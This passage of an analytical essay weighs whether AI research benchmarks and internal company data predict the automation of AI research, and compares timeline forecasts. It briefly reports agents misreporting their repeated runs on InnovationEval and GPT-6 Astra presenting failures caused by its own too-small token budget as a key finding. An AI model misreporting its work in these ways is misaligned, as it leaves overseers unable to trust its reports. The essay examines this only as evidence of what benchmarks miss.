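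Li and colleagues' tasks are closer to improving a given score, because their starting code is deliberately inefficient. InnovationEval is closer to inventing a new method, because it starts from a strong baseline, and so is MLS-Bench, which gives agents the best human methods at the outset. The difference in headroom therefore partly reflects how much known techniques can improve on the starting point. This fits the evidence on novelty, since agents scored high on Li and colleagues' tasks even though only three of their 252 solutions were novel.

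It also means that "given score" is a slightly misleading name for what separates the two groups. Agents on MLS-Bench can run tests and see some of the results, and those in Yang and colleagues' study got a score for every submission. Of the benchmarks in the table, only FrontierML deliberately hides the measure of success. Good feedback seems to help, as it did for AIRA2 on Kaggle contests, but a visible score doesn't make up for running out of known techniques to try.

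A direct test would hold the task fixed and change one condition at a time. FrontierML would be a good place to start, because Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of its challenges. Researchers could show one group of agents its hidden-evaluation score after each attempt and withhold the score from another group. They could test each group from two starting points, a simple program and the best known method. If agents did much better from the simple program whether or not they saw the score, the starting point would be the main reason that headroom looks smaller on benchmarks that ask agents to improve a given score.

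## Whether benchmark gains carry over to research work

Researchers at an AI company start with much less than benchmarks give an agent. Even FrontierML, where agents devise their own measures of progress, supplies the problem, and most other benchmarks also supply the data, the metric and the grader. An agent could therefore match the human record on every benchmark task and still be unable to do those researchers' jobs.

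Most of the AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) predicted that solving the engineering evaluations of the time would speed up AI research significantly, though they thought idea generation would be harder to automate. Agents have since come close to the top of several engineering benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, which Clark regards as effectively saturated. The prediction can now be compared with what has happened inside AI companies.

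### What the benchmarks leave out

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a frontier AI company's researchers into six phases and more than sixty tasks. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI rated each research task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, but the list of phases helps show how much of the job a benchmark covers. The last column here applies that list to AIRS-Bench.

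| Phase | What researchers do | What an AIRS-Bench agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | picks its next experiment on an assigned task |
| Design | develop research ideas and engineering plans | picks a method |
| Build | write code and create datasets | writes a program from scratch, using supplied data |
| Run | manage training runs, hardware and the serving of models to users | trains models on one GPU for a day |
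| Analyse | interpret experiments, deployed models and outside work | reads its own validation scores |
| Communicate | report findings, feedback and decisions | submits a file of predictions |

The "build" row doesn't show how much the work differs in scale. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Nobody else uses the program an AIRS-Bench agent writes, so the agent can't break a colleague's experiment and doesn't need to understand other people's code.

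Agents also get help with noticing wrong results. AIRA2's hidden grading, for example, kept faulty scoring code from misdirecting the search. In new research, nobody has the right answers to grade against, so researchers have to notice for themselves when a result looks too good or conflicts with something they saw earlier.

Most of these benchmarks don't grade honest reporting, because they grade a file of predictions, which contains no claims about how the agent produced it. The two agents that misreported their repeated runs on InnovationEval would have lost no points for doing so on AIRS-Bench.

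Taste, the ability to tell which ideas deserve months of work, is probably the hardest of these skills to test. The closest benchmark task is one in which Foster and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose between two programs. They could run both programs to see which was better, but a company that chooses between two research directions seldom pursues the rejected one far enough to learn whether it chose well.

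### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

Evidence from real work avoids some of these omissions, because researchers bring agents whatever problems they have. The most detailed published figures are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

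In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

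The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and almost tripled for the longer ones in seven months. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Suppose agents finish 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and that both kinds take a person two to four hours. If the share of easy tasks rises from 5% to 43%, the overall rate doubles from 23% to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved.

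The table could also have the opposite bias and understate the agents' improvement if the tasks within each time band became harder. OpenAI's September figures show researchers delegating more high-level and long tasks as the year went on. It isn't clear which bias is larger, though delegation would have to have changed a great deal to explain the whole rise.

The use of an AI classifier is another reason for caution. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, an automated judge passed almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did. If a classifier overrates work to the same degree every month, it would inflate the level of success more than the trend.

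Success also varied by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Part of the gap may reflect what counts as success. An agent watching a healthy run has little to do except report that it is healthy, while serving code has to work inside a large existing system. The 25% is perhaps the better measure of how well agents work in a shared codebase, though OpenAI's figures don't isolate the codebase's effect.

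These percentages cover only tasks that somebody thought worth giving to an agent, so they don't estimate how much of a researcher's job agents can do. OpenAI also sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's six phases and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI counted tokens, the word pieces that a model writes, and a decision to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than the code for it. Elsewhere in the September report, OpenAI says directly that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI said in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

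OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. This result is consistent with the announcement only if "can" means "sometimes does, with supervision". That is roughly what people expect of an intern, though much less than they expect of a colleague.

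### Epoch AI's grading of its own work

Epoch AI chose the tasks in advance and held agents to the standard it expects of its employees, whereas OpenAI graded whatever its staff delegated. Epoch AI's idea grew out of its *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which agents failed all the regular tasks that one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over to them.

For the October 2026 round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Graders checked the work against a rubric listing what they would look for in an employee's version. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

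The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean agents are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier items. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Any of the agents' work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

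A benchmark with a fixed metric can miss failures like one that occurred in a pilot experiment run by GPT-6 Astra. The agent gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the analysis followed from the data, but the conclusion was wrong because the agent didn't ask why so many runs had come back empty. A person who trusted the write-up would have been worse off than without the experiment.

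*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on a new set of six models. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for having agents check each other's work.

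An agent can easily average 82% without completing any task if a task counts as complete only when the agent meets every rubric item. Suppose a task has ten rubric items, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each item | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real rubric items aren't independent, and the last ones are probably the hardest. Still, the pattern suggests that the number of fully automated tasks could stay near zero while the average score climbs, then rise quickly. Hong and colleagues similarly expect people to hand over each task once agents pass its threshold.

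The count of zero also partly reflects how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task from the October evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If evaluators remove tasks when agents master them, agents will always fall short on the remaining ones, and the number of tasks removed is more informative.

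Epoch AI's staff analyse data and write about AI, and unlike staff at a frontier company, they don't train large models on big clusters. The evaluation is therefore better evidence about judgment and communication than about the engineering that OpenAI's figures cover. Its 11 tasks are also too few to support precise comparisons.

### Whether the research goes faster

A company could hand half its tasks to agents without making progress any faster. AI as Normal Technology makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

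overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part 10 times as fast | That part 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 |

When AI speeds up only half the work, going from 10 to 100 times as fast on that half adds little to overall speed, which then depends mostly on the slow parts, such as deciding what to try or waiting for a large training run to finish. This calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which is too pessimistic if researchers can switch to methods that rely more on the work AI has sped up. They might run many more small experiments and need fewer good guesses. But they can't switch completely, and OpenAI also expects the main bottlenecks to become computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate.

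Google DeepMind found in October 2026 that AI hadn't significantly sped up the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

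A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without AI's help, so AI could be contributing a lot even while the trend stays steady. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with a faster release schedule, but a lab can release models more often without improving them faster.

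The October finding is still the better evidence, because it compares progress with a measured trend, while the November remark is one executive's view of the causes. But neither has a comparison group, so nobody knows how fast Google DeepMind would have progressed in 2026 without agents.

OpenAI's data provide more support for acceleration. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown a lot. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) finds that OpenAI's base models have improved much faster since early 2026, but it doesn't separate the agents' contribution from other causes.

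### What developers use in place of maxed-out tests

Developers can't use a maxed-out benchmark to show that a new model is unable to automate AI research. Anthropic instead relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

A survey is useful because it puts the question directly to people who have watched the model work. But the respondents work for the company that wants to release the model, and there are only 16 of them. Even if they had all given the same answer and were a random sample of the staff, up to about 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95% confidence).

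OpenAI used a more concrete question in its survey, asking researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, giving up 40% of the people would make sense only if the agents raised output by at least two-thirds (1 / 0.6 = 1.67). If output grows with the square root of headcount, because colleagues duplicate work or wait for one another, the required gain drops to 29%, which is still substantial. However, the trade was hypothetical, and people often say they would give up more than they actually would.

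Companies can also measure how much their staff use agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher used just over $600 of agent output a day at list prices. By October the median was $2,400, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 workdays of effort in August for every human workday. These figures measure research inputs and are poor evidence of output. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's caution that spending can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or because the models and their scaffolds behave differently.

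A simpler indicator in the September report, how often researchers ask for help, may be more convincing because nobody had an obvious reason to make it look good. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main technical support channels also declined. People seem to have stopped asking because they were getting answers from agents. Fixing broken experiments is only one narrow part of research, but it used to take up experts' time.

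OpenAI's November report tracks the results of research through lines of code, experiments and its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Google DeepMind also relies on a capability index. These indexes measure how good the models built by people and agents together are. This seems a more sensible use of benchmarks than testing whether a model can do research, although a higher index can also come from more computing power.

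### Two readings of a benchmark gap

Benchmarks may overstate agents' research ability because designers keep only the tasks they can score. Epoch AI's evidence supports this interpretation most directly, since the newest models failed on judgment and selection, which automatic graders rarely test. Google DeepMind's steady trend and the failure of Kirgis and colleagues' agents on open-ended questions also support it.

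Agents' scores should also be discounted because some of the gains are shallow, and *An apple picking model for AI R&D* collects examples. One of the largest speed-ups on AlgoTune, 142-fold, came from replacing plain Python with calls to a fast numerical library. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two AI-contributed changes saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, compared with 21% for Muon, a human-designed optimizer. (Fable 5's later result on the optimizer version of the contest was much stronger.) A 142-fold speed-up is possible only when the starting code is very slow. Experts at a frontier company have already tuned the important code, so the same skill would gain much less there.

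Benchmarks could instead understate what agents can do by limiting computing power, testing older models and forbidding human help. The first two concerns are valid for particular results. A PaperBench attempt with GPT-5.5 cost $33, a small fraction of what OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day, and the published AIRS-Bench scores all come from older models. But better-funded runs with newer models would fix both problems, and the newest models still fell short when Epoch AI tested them.

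The complaint about human help is more important. In OpenAI's data, people intervened in over half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks, so agents working with people succeeded at least twice as often as agents alone. On a benchmark, most of the assisted attempts would have counted as failures, even if the help was a single sentence. METR's pilot study suggests that this help has become more valuable, since people using Fable 5 needed about half as long as people using Opus 4.6 to get the same result. According to Clark, the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems.

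The two readings are partly compatible because they concern different uses of agents. Benchmarks probably overstate how close agents are to replacing a researcher and understate how much agents can help one. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because direct measurements of how much agents help are scarce and most come from companies that sell them.

The most direct test of whether benchmark gains carry over is to compare the same models on benchmarks and on real work. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index but were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. The mismatch was smaller in October, when GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1, but the two tied at 65% on the work. With so few tasks, some of this is surely chance. Over longer periods, benchmark scores and real work have moved in the same direction. By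 July 2026 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about six times as many freelance projects as the best one in 2025, and OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on short tasks. A large rise in benchmark scores from one generation of models to the next is therefore decent evidence that agents have become more useful, but a small lead over a rival model is very weak evidence about which one a researcher should use.

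## Turning a shrinking gap into a date

A forecaster with several years of benchmark scores can fit a curve to them and use it to predict the month when agents will match people. The choice of curve can matter more than the scores. On AIRS-Bench, for example, the best average on the standard budget rose from 0.402 in February 2026 to 0.729 in August. Depending on the curve, agents would reach 0.95, which is close to the human record, between about 3 and 13 months after August.

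### Four curves through the same two scores

In a straight-line projection, agents gain the same amount every month. They gained 0.327 in six months, or 0.0545 a month, so closing the remaining gap of 0.221 would take about 4 months.

Another option is constant fractional shrinkage, which assumes that agents remove the same share of the remaining gap each month. The gap to the record fell from 0.598 to 0.271, so t months after August it is

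gap = 0.271 × e^(−kt), with k = ln(0.598 / 0.271) / 6 = 0.132.

At that rate, agents close about 12% of the remaining gap each month. Shrinking the gap to 0.05 takes ln(0.271 / 0.05) / 0.132, or about 13 months.

A logistic curve is S-shaped. Progress starts slowly, is fastest halfway to a ceiling K, and slows again near the ceiling. For a score s,

ln(s / (K − s)) = a + bt.

The ratio s / (K − s), the distance covered divided by the distance left, grows by the same factor every month. With a ceiling of 1, it rose from 0.67 to 2.69 in six months, so it doubles about every three months. A score of 0.95 needs a ratio of 19, which takes another 8.5 months. With a ceiling of 2, a score of 0.95 is still below the halfway point, so progress is speeding up and reaching that score takes only about 3 months.

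| Curve | Months to 0.95 | Months to 0.99 | Months to 1 | Months to 0.95 if the August score were 0.684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 2 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Straight line | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Logistic, ceiling 1 | 8.5 | 15.6 | never | 11.1 |
| Constant shrinkage | 12.8 | 25.0 | never | 17.3 |

These dates only show how much the answer depends on choices that the data can't settle, and none of them is a forecast. The two scores come from different language models and scaffolds, and all four curves can fit any two rising scores below the ceiling perfectly.

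Choosing a target of 0.99 instead of 0.95 delays the projected date by less than a month on the straight line and by a year on the constant-shrinkage curve. The last column uses the score that Foster and colleagues got from the same language model before they added a selector. That one change to the scaffold moves the dates by one to five months.

Neither kind of ceiling is clearly right for AIRS-Bench. Setting the ceiling at 1 means assuming that agents can never pass the human record on average, although they have already passed it on several tasks. Using the straight line or the higher ceiling means assuming that agents will improve on the hardest tasks as quickly as they did on the easy ones. More scores would help, but logistic curves with different ceilings look almost the same until progress begins to slow.

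### Adding time for what the benchmark omits

The best-known forecast that starts from benchmark headroom appears in a supplement to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch used a "benchmarks and gaps" model to predict when an AI company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as a system that does the coding side of AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers.

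The forecasters first extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems, to estimate when agents would match the best humans. They then listed the ways in which real engineering is harder than RE-Bench, and each forecaster estimated how long agents would need to close each gap.

| Gap | What agents still have to learn after RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Time horizon | tasks that take people much longer than eight hours |
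| Engineering complexity | working in large, complicated codebases |
| Feedback loops | working without a score supplied from outside |
| Parallel projects | handling several projects that affect one another |
| Specialisation | skills particular to frontier AI development |
| Cost and speed | doing all this cheaply and quickly enough |
| Other | difficulties that nobody listed |

The last step was to shorten these times, to allow for AI systems speeding up the research, and add them to the saturation date. As an invented example, suppose agents saturate RE-Bench in January 2026 and the gaps would take 36 months to close at the old pace. If AI help makes research 1.5 times as fast on average, they take 24 months, and the superhuman coder arrives in January 2028. A forecaster who thinks the gaps are twice as large gets January 2030 from the same benchmark scores.

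The real medians were similarly spread out, from 2027 for Jurkovic to 2032 for FutureSearch. The forecasters disagreed mostly because they judged the gaps differently, and no benchmark had measured those gaps.

The blogger titotal criticised the supplement at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One target was the assumption, which carried a lot of weight in the group's forecasts, that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and that the first takes d months. All the doublings together then take

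d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d.

In a forecasting model where the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time, whatever its starting value, the predicted date will be early almost regardless of how capable today's agents are.

Lifland accepted some of titotal's corrections and revised the models, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that if AI systems will eventually match people on tasks of every length, their horizon must become infinite at some point, which can't happen under steady exponential growth. This is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, but it doesn't show that the change has begun or how sharp it will be.

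The group later conceded much of the difficulty. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people who disagree about faster-than-exponential growth get vastly different dates. The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

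Events have supported adding gaps, though not their sizes. Matching an expert who has eight hours is probably no longer hard for agents, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing only about a third of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to forecast agents' scores with less guesswork. They fitted a line to language models' Elo ratings over time and an S-shaped curve linking those ratings to benchmark scores. The ratings came from people's votes on chatbot answers. Together, the line and the curve give a predicted score for any future date. They chose this method after testing several on older models, and applied it to three agent benchmarks, including RE-Bench.

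They predicted that the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, by the start of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because it left out recent gains from letting models think for longer, but the best score on the public leaderboard was only about 79%. Claude Mythos Preview later reached 93.9%. An error of eight points is respectable for a forecast made a year ahead, though the benchmark was probably easier to predict because it was past the slow start of its curve.

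Progress was also slower at first than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By July 2026 they had raised the overall figure to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

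The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for even faster progress in 2025, which might have meant agents completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August. In ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he noted that this hadn't happened and that there had been no very large jumps. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which was out by February 2026, could complete 12-hour tasks half the time. The fast case was off by about half a year, which matters much more for a forecast about 2027 than for one about decades.

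### Large gaps that closed quickly

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run that ARC Prize verified, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

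The 99-point gap mostly or entirely closed in eight months. The choice of setup alone changed Astra's score by about 30 points, more than Fable 5.2 needed to reach a perfect score. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test machine-learning research, but its history is a reason not to assume that a large gap will take a long time to close.

Converting scores to odds makes it possible to compare the speed of progress on different benchmarks. A score of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and if scores follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds double at regular intervals.

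| Benchmark | Period | Best score | Months for the odds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March to November 2026 | under 1% to 79% | under 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | eight months | 23.3% to 80.3% | 2.1 |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | September 2024 to December 2025 | 21.5% to 95.5% | 2.4 |
| MLE-bench, any medal in 24 hours | October 2024 to November 2026 | 17.1% to 70.7% | 7.0 |

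CORE-Bench and MLE-bench began with similar headroom at almost the same time, but the odds on CORE-Bench doubled about three times as fast. ARC-AGI-3 had the most headroom and lost it fastest. These benchmarks are not a random sample, since people tend to write about benchmarks whose scores are rising, but they show that the size of a gap is a poor guide to how long it will last.

Scores near zero are especially uninformative. If every task depends on one ability that models lack, models can improve for a long time without solving any task, and then solve many at once. Until then, their scores look the same as scores on a benchmark that will stay unsolved for a decade. Scores in the middle of the range are more informative because they show which tasks agents already solve and how fast agents are progressing on the rest.

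### Time horizons

There is no need to choose a ceiling when using a measure that doesn't have one. The most widely used measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of METR's researchers.

METR first estimated that horizons double every seven months. It later estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards, which *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, translates as a tenfold rise each year. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks to the set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a horizon of about a work week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months.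 The exponential trend has therefore held up well, and much better than most individual benchmarks.

Extending the trend to a date still requires assuming how quickly the horizon will double and how long a horizon would amount to automated research. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | Months, at 3.6 per doubling | Months, if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | Months, at 7 per doubling |
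|---|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| Tasks of any length | no limit | never | 36 | never |

Measurement error matters less than either assumption. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress. The doubling time could still be biased if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were also more skilled, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

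The more serious doubt is whether time horizons measured on tasks with checkable answers apply to research. METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the results. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with a time horizon of a work week on software tasks could have a much shorter one on choosing what to study.

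### Pretraining loss

The other measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the training that turns it into an assistant. Developers also express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means predicting the next word piece is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing between two equally likely options.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. It argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these results and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that perplexity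 fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

This result is surprising because standard scaling laws predict that each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same share of the loss remaining above some floor, so each increase should reduce loss by less than the one before.

The acceleration may be partly a delayed catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then released a model, known internally as Spud, that combined two years of research at about the point where the curve bends. If so, the earlier rate understates the underlying trend and the recent rate overstates it. Averaging the fall since February with the two years before it gives about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but it is simple and fits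 the timing. The next few models should show whether the fast rate lasts.

Loss also has a version of the ceiling problem, because some of any text is unpredictable and nobody knows how much. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If the lowest possible loss is 0, the model has made a sixth of the possible improvement, and if it is 0.40, the model has made half. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among the measure's problems and add that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

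In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve and notes that loss leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. That can be a lot. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

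A faster fall in pretraining loss is good evidence that the models underlying agents are improving faster. But human researchers have no pretraining loss that could serve as a target, so using the trend to predict a date for automated research requires guessing how low the loss must be.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The most influential recent forecasts rely on a rate of progress measured inside one company. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a METR team studied Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

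The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They concluded that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 would probably see the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than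 on the best human team without AI.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
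| Keeping only the runs of their main model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods starts with the headroom on a research benchmark. Benchmarks enter through the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no ceiling and can keep rising as long as someone supplies harder tests. The share of automated tasks is the closest measure in the table to a shrinking gap. It can't exceed 100%, so extending it requires choosing a curve, as on AIRS-Bench, but it has the advantage of describing real work.

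The methods produce dates that are closer together than their assumptions justify. Several use the same company's data or its employees' impressions, and the main model's date depends on METR's estimate. An error in that estimate would shift several of the dates together.

The same group's forecasts have also changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shifted Kokotajlo's median for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029. In November the whole group moved to 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is right, but revisions this large within a year suggest that the error bars should still be wide.

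Others moved in the same direction. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thinks the doubled pace shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments isn't yet preventing all speed-up, though it could still do so later.

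### The case for a later date

The strongest objection is that METR may have seen a one-off gain. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist compared the companies' capability scores in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

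Epoch AI also found that three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, rose at a steady rate throughout. The amount of acceleration therefore depends partly on whether a benchmark tests the skills developers have been training.

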